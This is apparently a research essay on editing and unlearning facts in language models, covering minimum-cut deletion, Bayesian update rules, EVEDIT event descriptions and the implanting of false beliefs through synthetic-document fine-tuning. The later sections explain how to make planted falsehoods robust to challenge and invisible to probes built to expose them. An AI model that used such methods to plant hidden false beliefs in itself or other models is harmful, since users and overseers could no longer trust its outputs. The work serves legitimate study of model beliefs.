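Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. One was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which also follows from their having the same father. They compared the method with deleting only the target facts and with deleting every supporting fact the search had found. These are the results for one of their five training methods, which also trains the model on facts it should keep. A support score of 1 means that every chain is broken.

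| Facts deleted | Number of facts | Qwen3.5-27B: support broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: support broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and minimum cut | about 235 | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 to 639 | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

The cut is a reasonable compromise here, though with the other four training methods only 75% to 78% of Qwen's nearby answers stayed the same. Part of the gain comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only training set to the same size, gradient ascent's score on Qwen rose from 0.80 to 0.87 without any cut. The cut raised it further, to 0.93, but changed more of the nearby answers.

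The support score counts a chain as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. A model that now names the wrong father for Ron therefore scores as well as one that answers "unknown", although only the second has given up a belief without adopting another. Training risks producing the first kind of model because the probabilities for the next word always add up to one, so making the right answer less likely makes other answers more likely, some of them false.

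The test of nearby facts leaves out all the supporting facts, including those the edit was supposed to preserve, so its scores don't show whether the model kept those.

### Is low confidence a good reason to give up a belief?

Weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it has some appeal, since a model loses less by forgetting a fact it only half knows, but confidence doesn't measure how entrenched a fact is. In the Louvre example, both chains from the museum to France end with the link "Paris is in France". If the model is 99% confident of every fact, cutting that link removes a total weight of 0.99, while any other cut takes two facts with a total weight of 1.98. The algorithm would therefore delete "Paris is in France", because the weight doesn't account for the thousands of other beliefs that depend on that fact.

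The AI's confidence in each supporting belief is a better guide to which one to remove when the editor is correcting an error. If the Louvre is not in France, at least one of the beliefs supporting the claim that it is must be false, and the least certain one is a reasonable choice. When the editor is protecting someone's privacy, the supporting beliefs may all be true. The AI may be less certain of one only because its subject is obscure, which is a poor reason to remove it.

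Wei and colleagues found that even weakly held facts helped the second model reconstruct the target, but the selection stage of the minimum-cut method ignores facts below its confidence threshold.

The algorithm accepts any weights, so an editor can weight each fact by an estimate of how much else depends on it, rather than by confidence, and give the facts that must stay weights too high for any cut to include them. In the Louvre example, this would protect "Paris is in France", so the cut would have to remove the museum's location and one of the beliefs about the painting.

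### How deep a removal has to go

Deep unlearning suits secrets that someone will try to work out, but other removals don't need to go as far. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) defines the target as the association between a question and its answer, such as a question about an author's birthplace and the name of the town. Removing that association may be enough for an editor who only wants the model to stop giving the answer when asked. An editor who needs the model to lose the knowledge itself can use a test like the one in *GONE* (2026), which uses questions about neighbouring facts to distinguish a real loss of knowledge from a surface refusal.

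The boundary is different when text is removed for copyright reasons. *DUSK* (2025) requires the model to lose the exact wording of the forgotten texts and any knowledge found only in them, but keep whatever other sources also support. The model should then behave like one that was never trained on those texts. If the publisher of a Paris guidebook demanded its removal, the model should lose the book's sentences and any facts that appeared nowhere else, but keep widely published facts, such as that the Louvre is in France.

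## Setting how strongly uncertain consequences should change

So far, each belief has had to change, stay the same or remain open. But many consequences of an edit only become more or less likely. If an editor changes where a man studied to an architecture school, he should become more likely to be an architect, though many people who study architecture never become architects. Marking this consequence "open" would allow any answer, so the editor has to specify how probable it should be.

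Philosophers use "credence" for the probability an agent gives to a belief. The two standard rules for changing credences, conditioning and imaging, can give very different results for the same edit.

### Conditioning and imaging

Conditioning discards every possibility in which the new fact *S* is false and scales up the rest until they add up to one. The new credence in *X* is

*c*(*X* | *S*) = *c*(*X* ∧ *S*) / *c*(*S*)

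Imaging, which Lewis proposed in 1976, moves all the probability of each world where *S* is false to the closest world where *S* is true, instead of discarding it. Each world where *S* is true keeps the probability it already had.

Suppose that a model is unsure where a man named Arthur Green studied and what he does for a living. The edit says that he studied at a school of architecture. Suppose also that the closest world always leaves him in the same job. With some invented numbers, the two rules give:

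| Possibility | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied architecture, is an architect | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Studied architecture, has another job | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Studied elsewhere, is an architect | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Studied elsewhere, has another job | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total probability that he is an architect** | **0.22** | **0.90** | **0.22** |

Conditioning is appropriate when an edit corrects a mistake. If the model had the wrong school on record for Green, the right one is strong evidence about his job, so 0.90 is sensible. If the edit instead records a change in the world, imaging is more appropriate. For example, if Green went back to university last year and has just graduated, his new degree is weak evidence about the job he already had.

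Some new graduates do change careers. More general versions of imaging can account for this by dividing a world's probability among several others, but the editor has to supply the proportions. If 30% of people in Green's position would become architects, the probability that he is an architect rises to 0.18 + 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.76, or about 0.45.

Conditioning and imaging each make the smallest possible change, in different senses. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, so if someone who studied architecture was nine times as likely to work as an architect as to have another job, that ratio stays the same. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded possibility only to the closest one that remains. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, examined the old claim that conditioning is the numerical form of revision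 and imaging the numerical form of update. They assumed that an agent believes whatever it gives a credence above some threshold, and compared the resulting beliefs with those that revision and update produce. They found conditions under which conditioning agrees with revision and imaging agrees with update, but found none under which conditioning agrees with update or imaging agrees with revision.

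An editor could use a threshold in the same way and put every consequence with a probability of at least 0.9 on the must-change list. The list needs care, because three independent consequences with a probability of 0.9 each have only a 0.73 chance of all being true.

Conditioning also has trouble with edits like the Louvre's because it divides by *c*(*S*), the probability the model gives the new fact. It fails if that probability is zero and works badly if it is tiny. Suppose a model gives "the Louvre is in Rome" a one-in-a-million chance, and 90% of that chance comes from worlds where Napoleon moved the museum. Conditioning would leave the model 90% confident that Napoleon moved it, even though nobody requested that change. Editors who overturn a firmly held belief should probably write down the likely consequences themselves instead of relying on what the model associates with a remote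 possibility.

### Evidence short of certainty

An editor may not want the new fact to become certain. Richard Jeffrey's rule handles evidence that gives *S* a probability *q* below one:

*c*′(*X*) = *q* · *c*(*X* | *S*) + (1 − *q*) · *c*(*X* | ¬*S*)

In Green's case, *c*(*X* | *S*) is 0.90, and the chance that he is an architect if he studied elsewhere is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. If the editor sets *q* at 0.95, the probability that he is an architect becomes 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.86. When *q* is 1, the rule is the same as conditioning.

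The rule assumes that the evidence bears only on where Green studied, not on the link between degree and occupation. A report that the school had been selling fake degrees would break that assumption, because it would also make the school's graduates less likely to be architects.

### A test with exact answers

A tester needs to know the right probabilities to measure how far an edited model falls short of these rules. Nobody can work out what a rational reader would conclude from all of an ordinary language model's training data. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a model from scratch on an artificial corpus and compared its edited beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian agent.

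They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". For each fact, the corpus has ten such sentences, at least six of which name the correct object. The ten relations form five pairs, and in each pair one relation affects the other. For example, a place of education makes some occupations more likely, and a place of birth makes some citizenships more likely. The corpus also contains sentences labeled true or false and sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". It totals 204 million tokens. The model has 83 million parameters and learned more than 90% of the facts.

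The Bayesian agent learns from the same corpus by counting. It begins with one imaginary observation of every possible object, which statisticians call a uniform Dirichlet prior, and adds one for each sentence it reads. The probability of object *o* is then

*p*(*o* | *s*, *r*) = (1 + *n*<sub>*o*</sub>) / (*V* + *N*)

where *n*<sub>*o*</sub> is the number of sentences that give *o* for this subject and relation, *N* is the number that give any object, and *V* is the number of possible objects.

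For example, suppose there are five schools, and eight of the ten sentences about Green's education name a law school while two name the school of architecture. The probability that he studied architecture is (1 + 2) / (5 + 10) = 0.20. An edit is treated as additional sentences stating the new fact, and the published results always use the smallest number of sentences that raises the fact's probability to at least 0.95. Here that number is 225, since (3 + 225) / (15 + 225) = 0.95.

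For a downstream fact, the agent averages over the possible upstream ones:

*p*(*o*<sub>*d*</sub> | *s*) = Σ<sub>*o*<sub>*u*</sub></sub> *p*(*o*<sub>*d*</sub> | *o*<sub>*u*</sub>) · *p*(*o*<sub>*u*</sub> | *s*)

This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule. If 90% of the architecture school's students become architects and 5% of other students do, the edit raises Green's probability of being an architect from 0.22 to 0.86.

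Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases. They edited the model with a light form of fine-tuning that closely resembles ROME, training it for 40 steps on the requested sentence alone. They then measured how often its top answer matched the Bayesian agent's, and how far its probabilities were from the agent's on average. These are the results for edits that should have changed the answer to the downstream question:

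| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The downstream fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation as the edit | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another subject, downstream relation | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In one case, the edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied. In this artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly.

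The drop from 97% to 1% could happen without the model forgetting anything, because the right answer changed and a model that kept its old one would score close to zero. Averaging over all the edits partly hides this failure. Downstream accuracy fell only from 93% to 76%, because many of the edits didn't change the best downstream answer. The model's probabilities were already far from the Bayesian ones before editing, with an error of 0.34, even where its top answers were right.

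The edits also didn't carry over to a much simpler consequence. A model should assign the same probability to Coates having studied at a certain university as to the sentence saying so being true. The average gap between these two probabilities grew from 0.38 before editing to 0.53 afterwards. The tests with "and", "or" and "not" are less informative because the model had never properly learned what these words mean.

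Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They tried only one editing method, and they gave the Bayesian agent the correct list of which relations depend on which. A different agent could also give different targets. For example, an agent that assumes Harvard and Yale graduates have similar occupations might use evidence about one group to predict the occupations of the other.

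The results also apply only to corrections, because the agent treats each edit as more evidence about an unchanged world. If Coates had gone back to university late in life, for example, keeping her old occupation might have been the right response.

### Larger models

Slocum and colleagues tested loosely implied consequences in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. After planting the false belief that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, they asked the model to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompting and synthetic document fine-tuning generally affected such estimates, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. However, the grader, another language model, checked only whether an answer fitted the false fact better than the true one, so an estimate that rose ten times too much would still have passed.

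Other experiments put new evidence in the prompt, where its proper effect is easier to calculate. By Bayes' rule, evidence *E* should change the log odds between two hypotheses *A* and *B* by the logarithm of *c*(*E* | *A*) / *c*(*E* | *B*). In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used models' token probabilities to measure both the expected change and the actual one. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". Larger models followed the rule more closely, but every model's log odds changed too little. Even for the largest model, with about 15 billion parameters, the slope of actual against expected changes was 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1.

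Models can also change their credences too much in response to evidence. In a diagnostic experiment in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model that began with a high credence dropped to 0.51 after evidence was added to its prompt, as though the initial credence had been ignored. Combining the initial credence with the evidence by explicit calculation gave 0.74.

Models update probabilities much more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins, told models exactly how likely each experimental result was for each class, and asked for probabilities as the results came in. Models that answered immediately did badly. With reasoning turned on, recent models came close to the exact answer, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 identified proteins as well as an ideal agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a harder version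 of the task until it was allowed to run its own code, when it also matched the ideal agent.

These models were given all the relevant odds, unlike a model whose weights have been edited. Still, the result suggests that if an editor puts the new fact and the odds in the prompt, a reasoning model can do much of the arithmetic.

The same experiments are a reason to test beliefs in separate conversations. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini's answers broke them in only 10% of scenarios. A tester who asks about Green's degree and his occupation in the same conversation may see more consistency than users will.

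Fine-tuning can also bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on learning a traveller's preferences and recommending flights. One had trained on the flights that travellers chose, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. On new cases, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time and the second 84%. This suggests that editors should train a model on the best guess from the evidence even when they know the truth, although the study did not test editing.

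### How firmly the model should hold the new belief

Two beliefs can have the same probability but differ in how much later evidence should change them. In the counting model, 228 observations out of 240 and 2,280 out of 2,400 both give 0.95. After 50 contrary sentences, the first falls to 0.79 and the second only to 0.93. An editor who expects users to argue with the edited model may want the belief based on more observations.

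Giving an edited belief the right resistance to new evidence may be difficult. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examined models' beliefs about the rate of a random event, such as how often a biased coin lands heads. Copying internal states or adding a steering direction did not make a belief based on a short record as resistant to new evidence as one based on a long record. The experiments did not include weight edits, which may cause a different problem. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that a long series of edits made models worse at separating good evidence from bad, even though their general accuracy held up.

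### Background beliefs

The right probability also depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple is an instance of the second sentence, so seeing one should seemingly make us more confident that all ravens are black.

The usual solution to the raven paradox is that seeing a green apple should raise our confidence that all ravens are black, but by an amount that depends on how many objects we think we haven't seen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen, discovering that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions remain unseen, the apple makes almost no difference. Two people who disagree about the number of unseen objects can therefore rationally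 draw different conclusions from the same apple.

In the Green example, too, a model that estimates that 90% of architecture students become architects should respond differently to the same edit than one that estimates 40%. A tester who sees only the final answer can't tell a faulty update from a reasonable one based on unusual background beliefs.

One remedy is to ask the model for those beliefs first. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models give in to users' opinions, takes the probabilities a model states before it sees new evidence, uses Bayes' rule to compute how they should change, and compares the result with the model's revised answer. This tests consistency, but a model that thought 2% of architecture students became architects could still pass. If the editor cares about the answer itself, the strength of the link between degree and occupation belongs among the beliefs held fixed.

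### Where the numbers come from

For real facts, someone has to estimate those strengths. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. If an edit adds the fact that the species is a vertebrate, what probability should the model give to its being venomous? Most people don't know enough to answer, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are generally poor at estimating probabilities.

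Combining the experts' answers also hides any disagreement among them. If half say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. A majority vote discards the minority's answers entirely.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) presents SoftEdit, a method that trains a model to give each plausible answer to a question in the same proportion as people did. The paper points out that earlier editing methods assume a single correct answer, which lowers the probability of every other plausible one. The edit also has to spread to similar questions without overwriting real differences between them, so the training includes versions of the question in which one answer is clearly right.

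This works well for reproducing human opinion, as in a simulated survey. It is less suitable for the venomous species, because the share of people who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is true. Where records exist, as for the careers of a university's graduates, the editor can use frequencies instead. Otherwise, the editor might specify a range, such as 60% to 90%, and fail the model only if its answer falls outside it.

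### Two places to look for confidence

Suppose the editor settles on an 86% probability that Green is an architect. The model could express this by giving "architect" a probability of 0.86 as the next word, or by replying "an architect, I'm 86% sure" with a probability of nearly one. Hase and colleagues warn that an edit may change the wrong one. Raising the probability of "architect" may not affect the confidence stated in the model's replies. Training the model to produce the full sentence will make it look almost certain to anyone who measures only the next word.

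They don't think an editor can rely on only a model's stated confidence or only its token probabilities, since nobody knows which better reflects what the model believes. Training on human ratings encourages models to state their doubts or leave them out, and it can make token probabilities less reliable.

Later evidence favours using stated probabilities for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief about a case from many different responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive value a single stated probability retained. It retained over 90% for the best models but much less for weak ones. A tester can also compare a model's stated probabilities with ones read from its internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a way to score both by how closely their changes follow Bayes' rule as new evidence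 comes in.

An editor should therefore include the 86% in the specification, along with how to measure it, and check at least one task that requires the model to act on the belief without stating it. For example, a tester could ask the edited model to write a short biography of Green several times and count how often it describes him as an architect.

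## Writing the specification down and teaching it to the model

An editor who has made these decisions still has to write them down in a form that determines the three lists and that a model can learn from. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, give a formal definition of what such a document has to contain. The editor states the edit *E* and names the held-fixed beliefs *A*, which the paper calls the deduction anchor. Everything that follows from the two together is the editing boundary:

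boundary = Cn(*A* ∪ *E*)

The editor then deletes each old belief that the boundary contradicts, and works out what follows from the remaining beliefs and the edit:

*D* = {*p* ∈ *K* : ¬*p* ∈ Cn(*A* ∪ *E*)}

*K*′ = Cn((*K* \ *D*) ∪ *E*)

This works only if the beliefs that survive don't jointly imply anything that the boundary denies.

Suppose we hold fixed three of the six beliefs about the Louvre: "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy" and "the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre". The boundary then puts both the museum and the painting in Rome, and therefore in Italy. This contradicts the old beliefs that the Louvre is in Paris, that the Louvre is in France, and that the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris. Deleting those leaves only the fixed beliefs, which are consistent with the edit.

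### Holding too much fixed, or nothing

It would save work to hold fixed every old belief that the edit alone doesn't contradict. Liu and colleagues think the RippleEdits benchmark implicitly does this. The Louvre example shows why it fails:

1. A building stands in only one city, so the edit contradicts "the Louvre is in Paris", and that belief goes.
2. The edit alone doesn't contradict "the Louvre is in France", because Rome might be a French city. That belief is held fixed.
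3. The edit alone doesn't contradict "Rome is in Italy" either, because the museum might be in Italy. That belief is held fixed too.
4. The edit and "Rome is in Italy" together imply that the Louvre is in Italy, and so not in France.
5. The boundary now contains both "the Louvre is in France" and its negation.

Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the boundary contains every sentence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edited model would have to accept every proposition. But their formula requires the editor to delete every old belief, because the boundary includes each one's negation. The model is left with the edit and whatever follows from it alone.

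Holding nothing fixed also fails. The boundary then contains only the edit and its rewordings, which contradict just one of the six beliefs, "the Louvre is in Paris". The model keeps "the Louvre is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", which can't both be true once the Louvre is in Rome, so this time *K*′ itself is contradictory.

A real model with contradictory beliefs doesn't start to believe everything. Liu and colleagues expected it to become less certain, since it can't give two rival answers a high probability at once. They took two cities in different countries, told several models that the first was near the second, and asked which country the first was in. The models became less sure of the right answer, and those that reasoned better seemed to lose more certainty. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the models did anything wrong, because someone who hears from a trusted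 source that Paris is near Tokyo should also be less sure which country Paris is in.

### What the definition leaves to the editor

Liu and colleagues prove that there is always some workable set of beliefs to hold fixed for an edit like this. Their proof goes through the old beliefs in order and keeps each one that is consistent with the edit and with those already kept. The result depends on the order. If "Rome is in Italy" comes before "the Louvre is in France", the museum ends up in Italy, and in the opposite order Rome ends up in France. The proof therefore doesn't solve Goodman's problem of cotenability, because the editor still has to choose which beliefs to keep.

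The definition can also produce a contradiction when beliefs are left on the open list. For the sake of the mathematics, Liu and colleagues assume that the model's beliefs already include everything that follows from them. Suppose the model believes that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays. It also believes that the Louvre is not in Rome, which implies "either the Louvre is not in Rome or it doesn't close on Tuesdays". If the editor leaves the closing day open, the boundary contradicts neither the belief about Tuesdays nor the either-or belief, so both survive. But once the edit places the Louvre in Rome, the two beliefs can't both be true. To avoid this, the held-fixed beliefs and the edit would have to settle every old belief, leaving nothing open.

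As with contraction, the solution is to use a belief base, which leaves out the either-or sentence. The editor removes the beliefs that should be open and applies the definition to the rest.

### Event descriptions

Liu and colleagues replace the bare fact with a short description of an event that would make it true, and rely on the description to imply which beliefs stay fixed instead of asking editors to list them. To build a benchmark, they started with the 21,918 edits in CounterFact and had GPT-3.5 discard those that no future event could bring about. GPT-3.5 then wrote event descriptions for the remaining 15,157. In one, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025.

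Each test event comes with five questions, one of which can't be answered from the description. For example, the right answer to "What instrument did Toko Yasuda play until 2023?" is the violin, but for "How many hours did she practise the piano every day?" it is "I don't know". Testers can use questions like the second one to score the open list.

The format handles changes in the world better than corrections, because an event happens at a particular time and doesn't change earlier history. "The Louvre moved to Rome" therefore works as an event description, but "the Louvre has always been in Rome" doesn't. For a correction, an editor could instead describe the discovery of the error, as some of the invented news stories in the first step did.

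To teach the events to a model, Liu and colleagues developed a method they call Self-Edit. The unedited model reads the description, makes up questions about it and answers them, with "I don't know" where the description gives no answer. They then train the model to respond to each question by reciting the description and giving the answer. For comparison, they also split the descriptions into triples for ROME and similar methods, and tried putting the descriptions in the prompt. These are the scores for an early chat model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on an automatic measure of consistency with the event, where 1 is best:

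| Method | One event: answerable questions | One event: unanswerable questions | 59 events: answerable questions | 59 events: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| ROME | 0.34 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Self-Edit | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The prompt works best for a single event, but its advantage disappears when 59 descriptions have to share it.

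Neither method taught the model to reliably identify questions it couldn't answer. After Self-Edit, the model answered "I don't know" to 32% of the unanswerable questions, and only 30% of its "I don't know" answers were to such questions. If it had given that answer at random, the second figure would have been about 20%, since one question in five was unanswerable. The training data may be part of the problem, because the model generated the answers it was trained on. In one published example, the method trains the model on an answer stating that Yasuda had played the violin professionally for ten years, which the description doesn't mention.

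### Universe contexts

A longer description can specify more of the beliefs that should change. Slocum and colleagues write descriptions of a world where the new fact is true, which they call "universe contexts". These include background, supporting evidence and some of the fact's consequences.

The example of inverse-cube gravity shows how much a description may have to cover. Under an inverse-cube law, the time a planet takes to complete a circular orbit is proportional to the square of its distance from the sun. (Under the real law, it is proportional to the distance to the power of 1.5.) The editor can keep Earth's year at 365 days by adjusting the strength of gravity, but Mars is 1.52 times as far from the sun, so its year would grow from 1.9 Earth years to 2.3. A slight disturbance would also send a planet spiralling into the sun or away from it. An editor who wants the model to believe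 both in this law and in a solar system billions of years old has to invent something that holds the planets in place, or declare that the edit doesn't extend to astronomy.

Descriptions can also cause unintended changes. Another of the false facts is that Kansas voters passed a constitutional amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections, when they actually rejected it. The universe context says the amendment passed by 52% to 48% because of high rural turnout, and that a six-week ban took effect. It also calls the amendment "Value the Unborn" instead of its real name, "Value Them Both". The edit didn't need a new name, but the trained model used it. Anything in the description becomes part of the edit, so an editor should check each sentence against the must-stay list.

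A language model turns a universe context into training data by listing types of document, coming up with ideas for each type, writing the documents, and then criticising and revising them. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Each synthetic document began with a special marker, which the model was not trained to produce. The marker and the web pages were meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, and generating a set cost about $80 per fact with the model the team mainly used.

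They also tested which properties of the documents mattered. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context and having them state its claims more directly strengthened the belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but variety helped a great deal on questions about indirect consequences. An editor who cares about scope therefore needs documents that use the new fact in many different settings, which for the Louvre might include train timetables, insurance policies and school trips.

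### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested 24 false facts, in four classes:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days, and the tariffs never took effect. |
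| Events before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |

The tests measured generality, robustness and internal representation. For generality, the model made estimates like the one about bakeries' maintenance costs, and did practical tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. For robustness, the experimenters warned the model that some of its training was false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had it debate another model over four turns. For internal representation, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones, and then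 applied the probes to the implanted facts.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in tasks and indirect reasoning | usually | rarely | usually, but less for egregious facts |
| Keeps the fact when challenged | often gives it up | weak from the start | usually, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probes read the fact as true | usually, except for egregious facts | poor | usually, except for egregious facts |
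| Probes trained to expose implanted facts fail to do so | rarely | rarely | for all facts after the cutoff and 3 of 5 before it |

AlphaEdit did badly partly because it needs short facts with a clear subject and object. The experimenters had to break each universe context into single sentences and rewrite them in that form. Sentences detailed enough to make sense on their own gave the method an imprecise target, while shorter ones didn't form a coherent story. Rewriting each claim in many different ways didn't consistently improve the results.

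The last row of the table comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which the experimenters had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. This test is the strictest, but failing it doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that wording.

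Longer reasoning didn't weaken the beliefs either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that nobody has trained models to question their own firm beliefs, so later models might do it better.

### Why implausible facts stay brittle

The best predictor of success was the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. Implausible facts also needed more distinct documents. When the experimenters cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, repeating them to keep the amount of training constant, belief in plausible facts was unaffected, but belief in one egregious fact, about a supposed custom among programmers,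 fell from 80% to 50%.

A likely explanation is that an egregious fact has a huge must-change list, and the documents cover only part of it. For example, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity still had other physics knowledge that fit an inverse-square law. A question that brings up that knowledge can lead the model to reject the new fact. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

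One result complicates this explanation. When the experimenters pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted belief, the models generally kept the belief and explained the conflict away, often with vague appeals to nuance. Contradictory facts seem to weaken an implanted belief less than a complete alternative account does. Models gave up many implanted beliefs when a simulated web search returned a full description of the real facts. But a search result supporting the false fact swayed an ordinary model about as much, so the models may have been trusting search results more than doubting their implanted beliefs.

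### One model for many facts

Teaching a model with synthetic documents requires writing new documents and retraining the model for each new fact. To try to avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a labelled slot in the prompt. They then put new facts in the slot. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

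On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model believed 9% of new facts before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On estimates and causal questions, it did almost as well as models trained separately on each fact, but it abandoned a new fact more easily than they did when a user pushed back. Further training helped by rewarding it for not citing the prompt, but it still did worse than the separately trained models.

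Egregious facts were again a weak point. Events after the end of the training data were also a weak point, although Slocum and colleagues had found them among the easiest to implant. A model whose training data doesn't cover an event has no memory of it that could be confused with the prompt, so it tends to name the prompt as its source.

The format of the fact matters for using a full specification this way. When Sutradhar and Roger replaced the single sentence in the slot with a news article or policy document, the share of facts the model believed fell from 77% to about 40%. After the further training, the share was at least 69% in every format.

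Results were less encouraging on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on about 90% of the new facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. The experimenters also read the smaller model's internal activations for words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact and mostly absent in the trained model. This suggests the smaller model wasn't internally rejecting the facts, though the measure would miss disbelief that takes another form.

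### Is there one set of beliefs to specify?

All of this assumes that a model has a set of beliefs that an editor can describe. Hase and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Language models learn from text by millions of writers who disagree with each other, so a model may simulate whichever speaker the context suggests, and an editor would then have to say whose beliefs to change. Alternatively, a model may be more like a database, which stores what people put into it without keeping it consistent. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* takes the similar view that models have no crisp beliefs, only a collection of tendencies to behave as if they believed things.

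The work on belief depth provides some evidence that an edited model isn't only playing a part. If it were, it should act like a model told to pretend that the fact is true. Slocum and colleagues compared the two. The pretending model gave the false answers to ordinary questions but dropped many of them when told to examine its reasoning or when a false answer would have caused real harm. The model trained on documents was much more likely to keep its answers in both situations, at least for facts that weren't egregious.

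The distinction between believing and pretending, whatever its basis, measurably affects what a model learns. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on synthetic documents that each began with a warning that the document was false. The model still came to believe the plausible facts. In another, researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a false account was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers.

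The comparison with a database fits the evidence less well. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. One model learned that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it built the supposed effect into its code, which it wouldn't have done if it had only stored sentences.

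But other results favour the sceptics. The model that used inverse-cube gravity in one context and rejected it in another is hard to describe as having a single belief about gravity. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. These were attitudes to disputed subjects rather than isolated facts, so the results may be compatible with the success with cake temperatures, but they suggest that this success may not extend to every kind of belief.

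An editor can make the weaker assumption that a model gives fairly stable answers when it speaks for itself as an assistant. The evidence supports this for plausible facts. The specification should then state which voice and which situations it covers. For example, a model edited to believe the Louvre is in Rome should still be able to write a novel set in the Louvre in Paris.

### A complete specification

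The following specification treats the Louvre edit as a change in the world and uses the decisions from the earlier steps.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit | The Louvre is in Rome. |
| Kind and date | A change in the world. The museum closed in Paris in January 2025 and opened in Rome on 1 June 2025. |
| What moved | The institution, its name and everything in its Paris galleries. The old palace and its glass pyramid did not move. |
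| Cause | An agreement between the French and Italian governments. |
| Held fixed | Rome is in Italy. Paris is in France. The *Mona Lisa* and the rest of the collection are in the Louvre. The French state owns the collection. |
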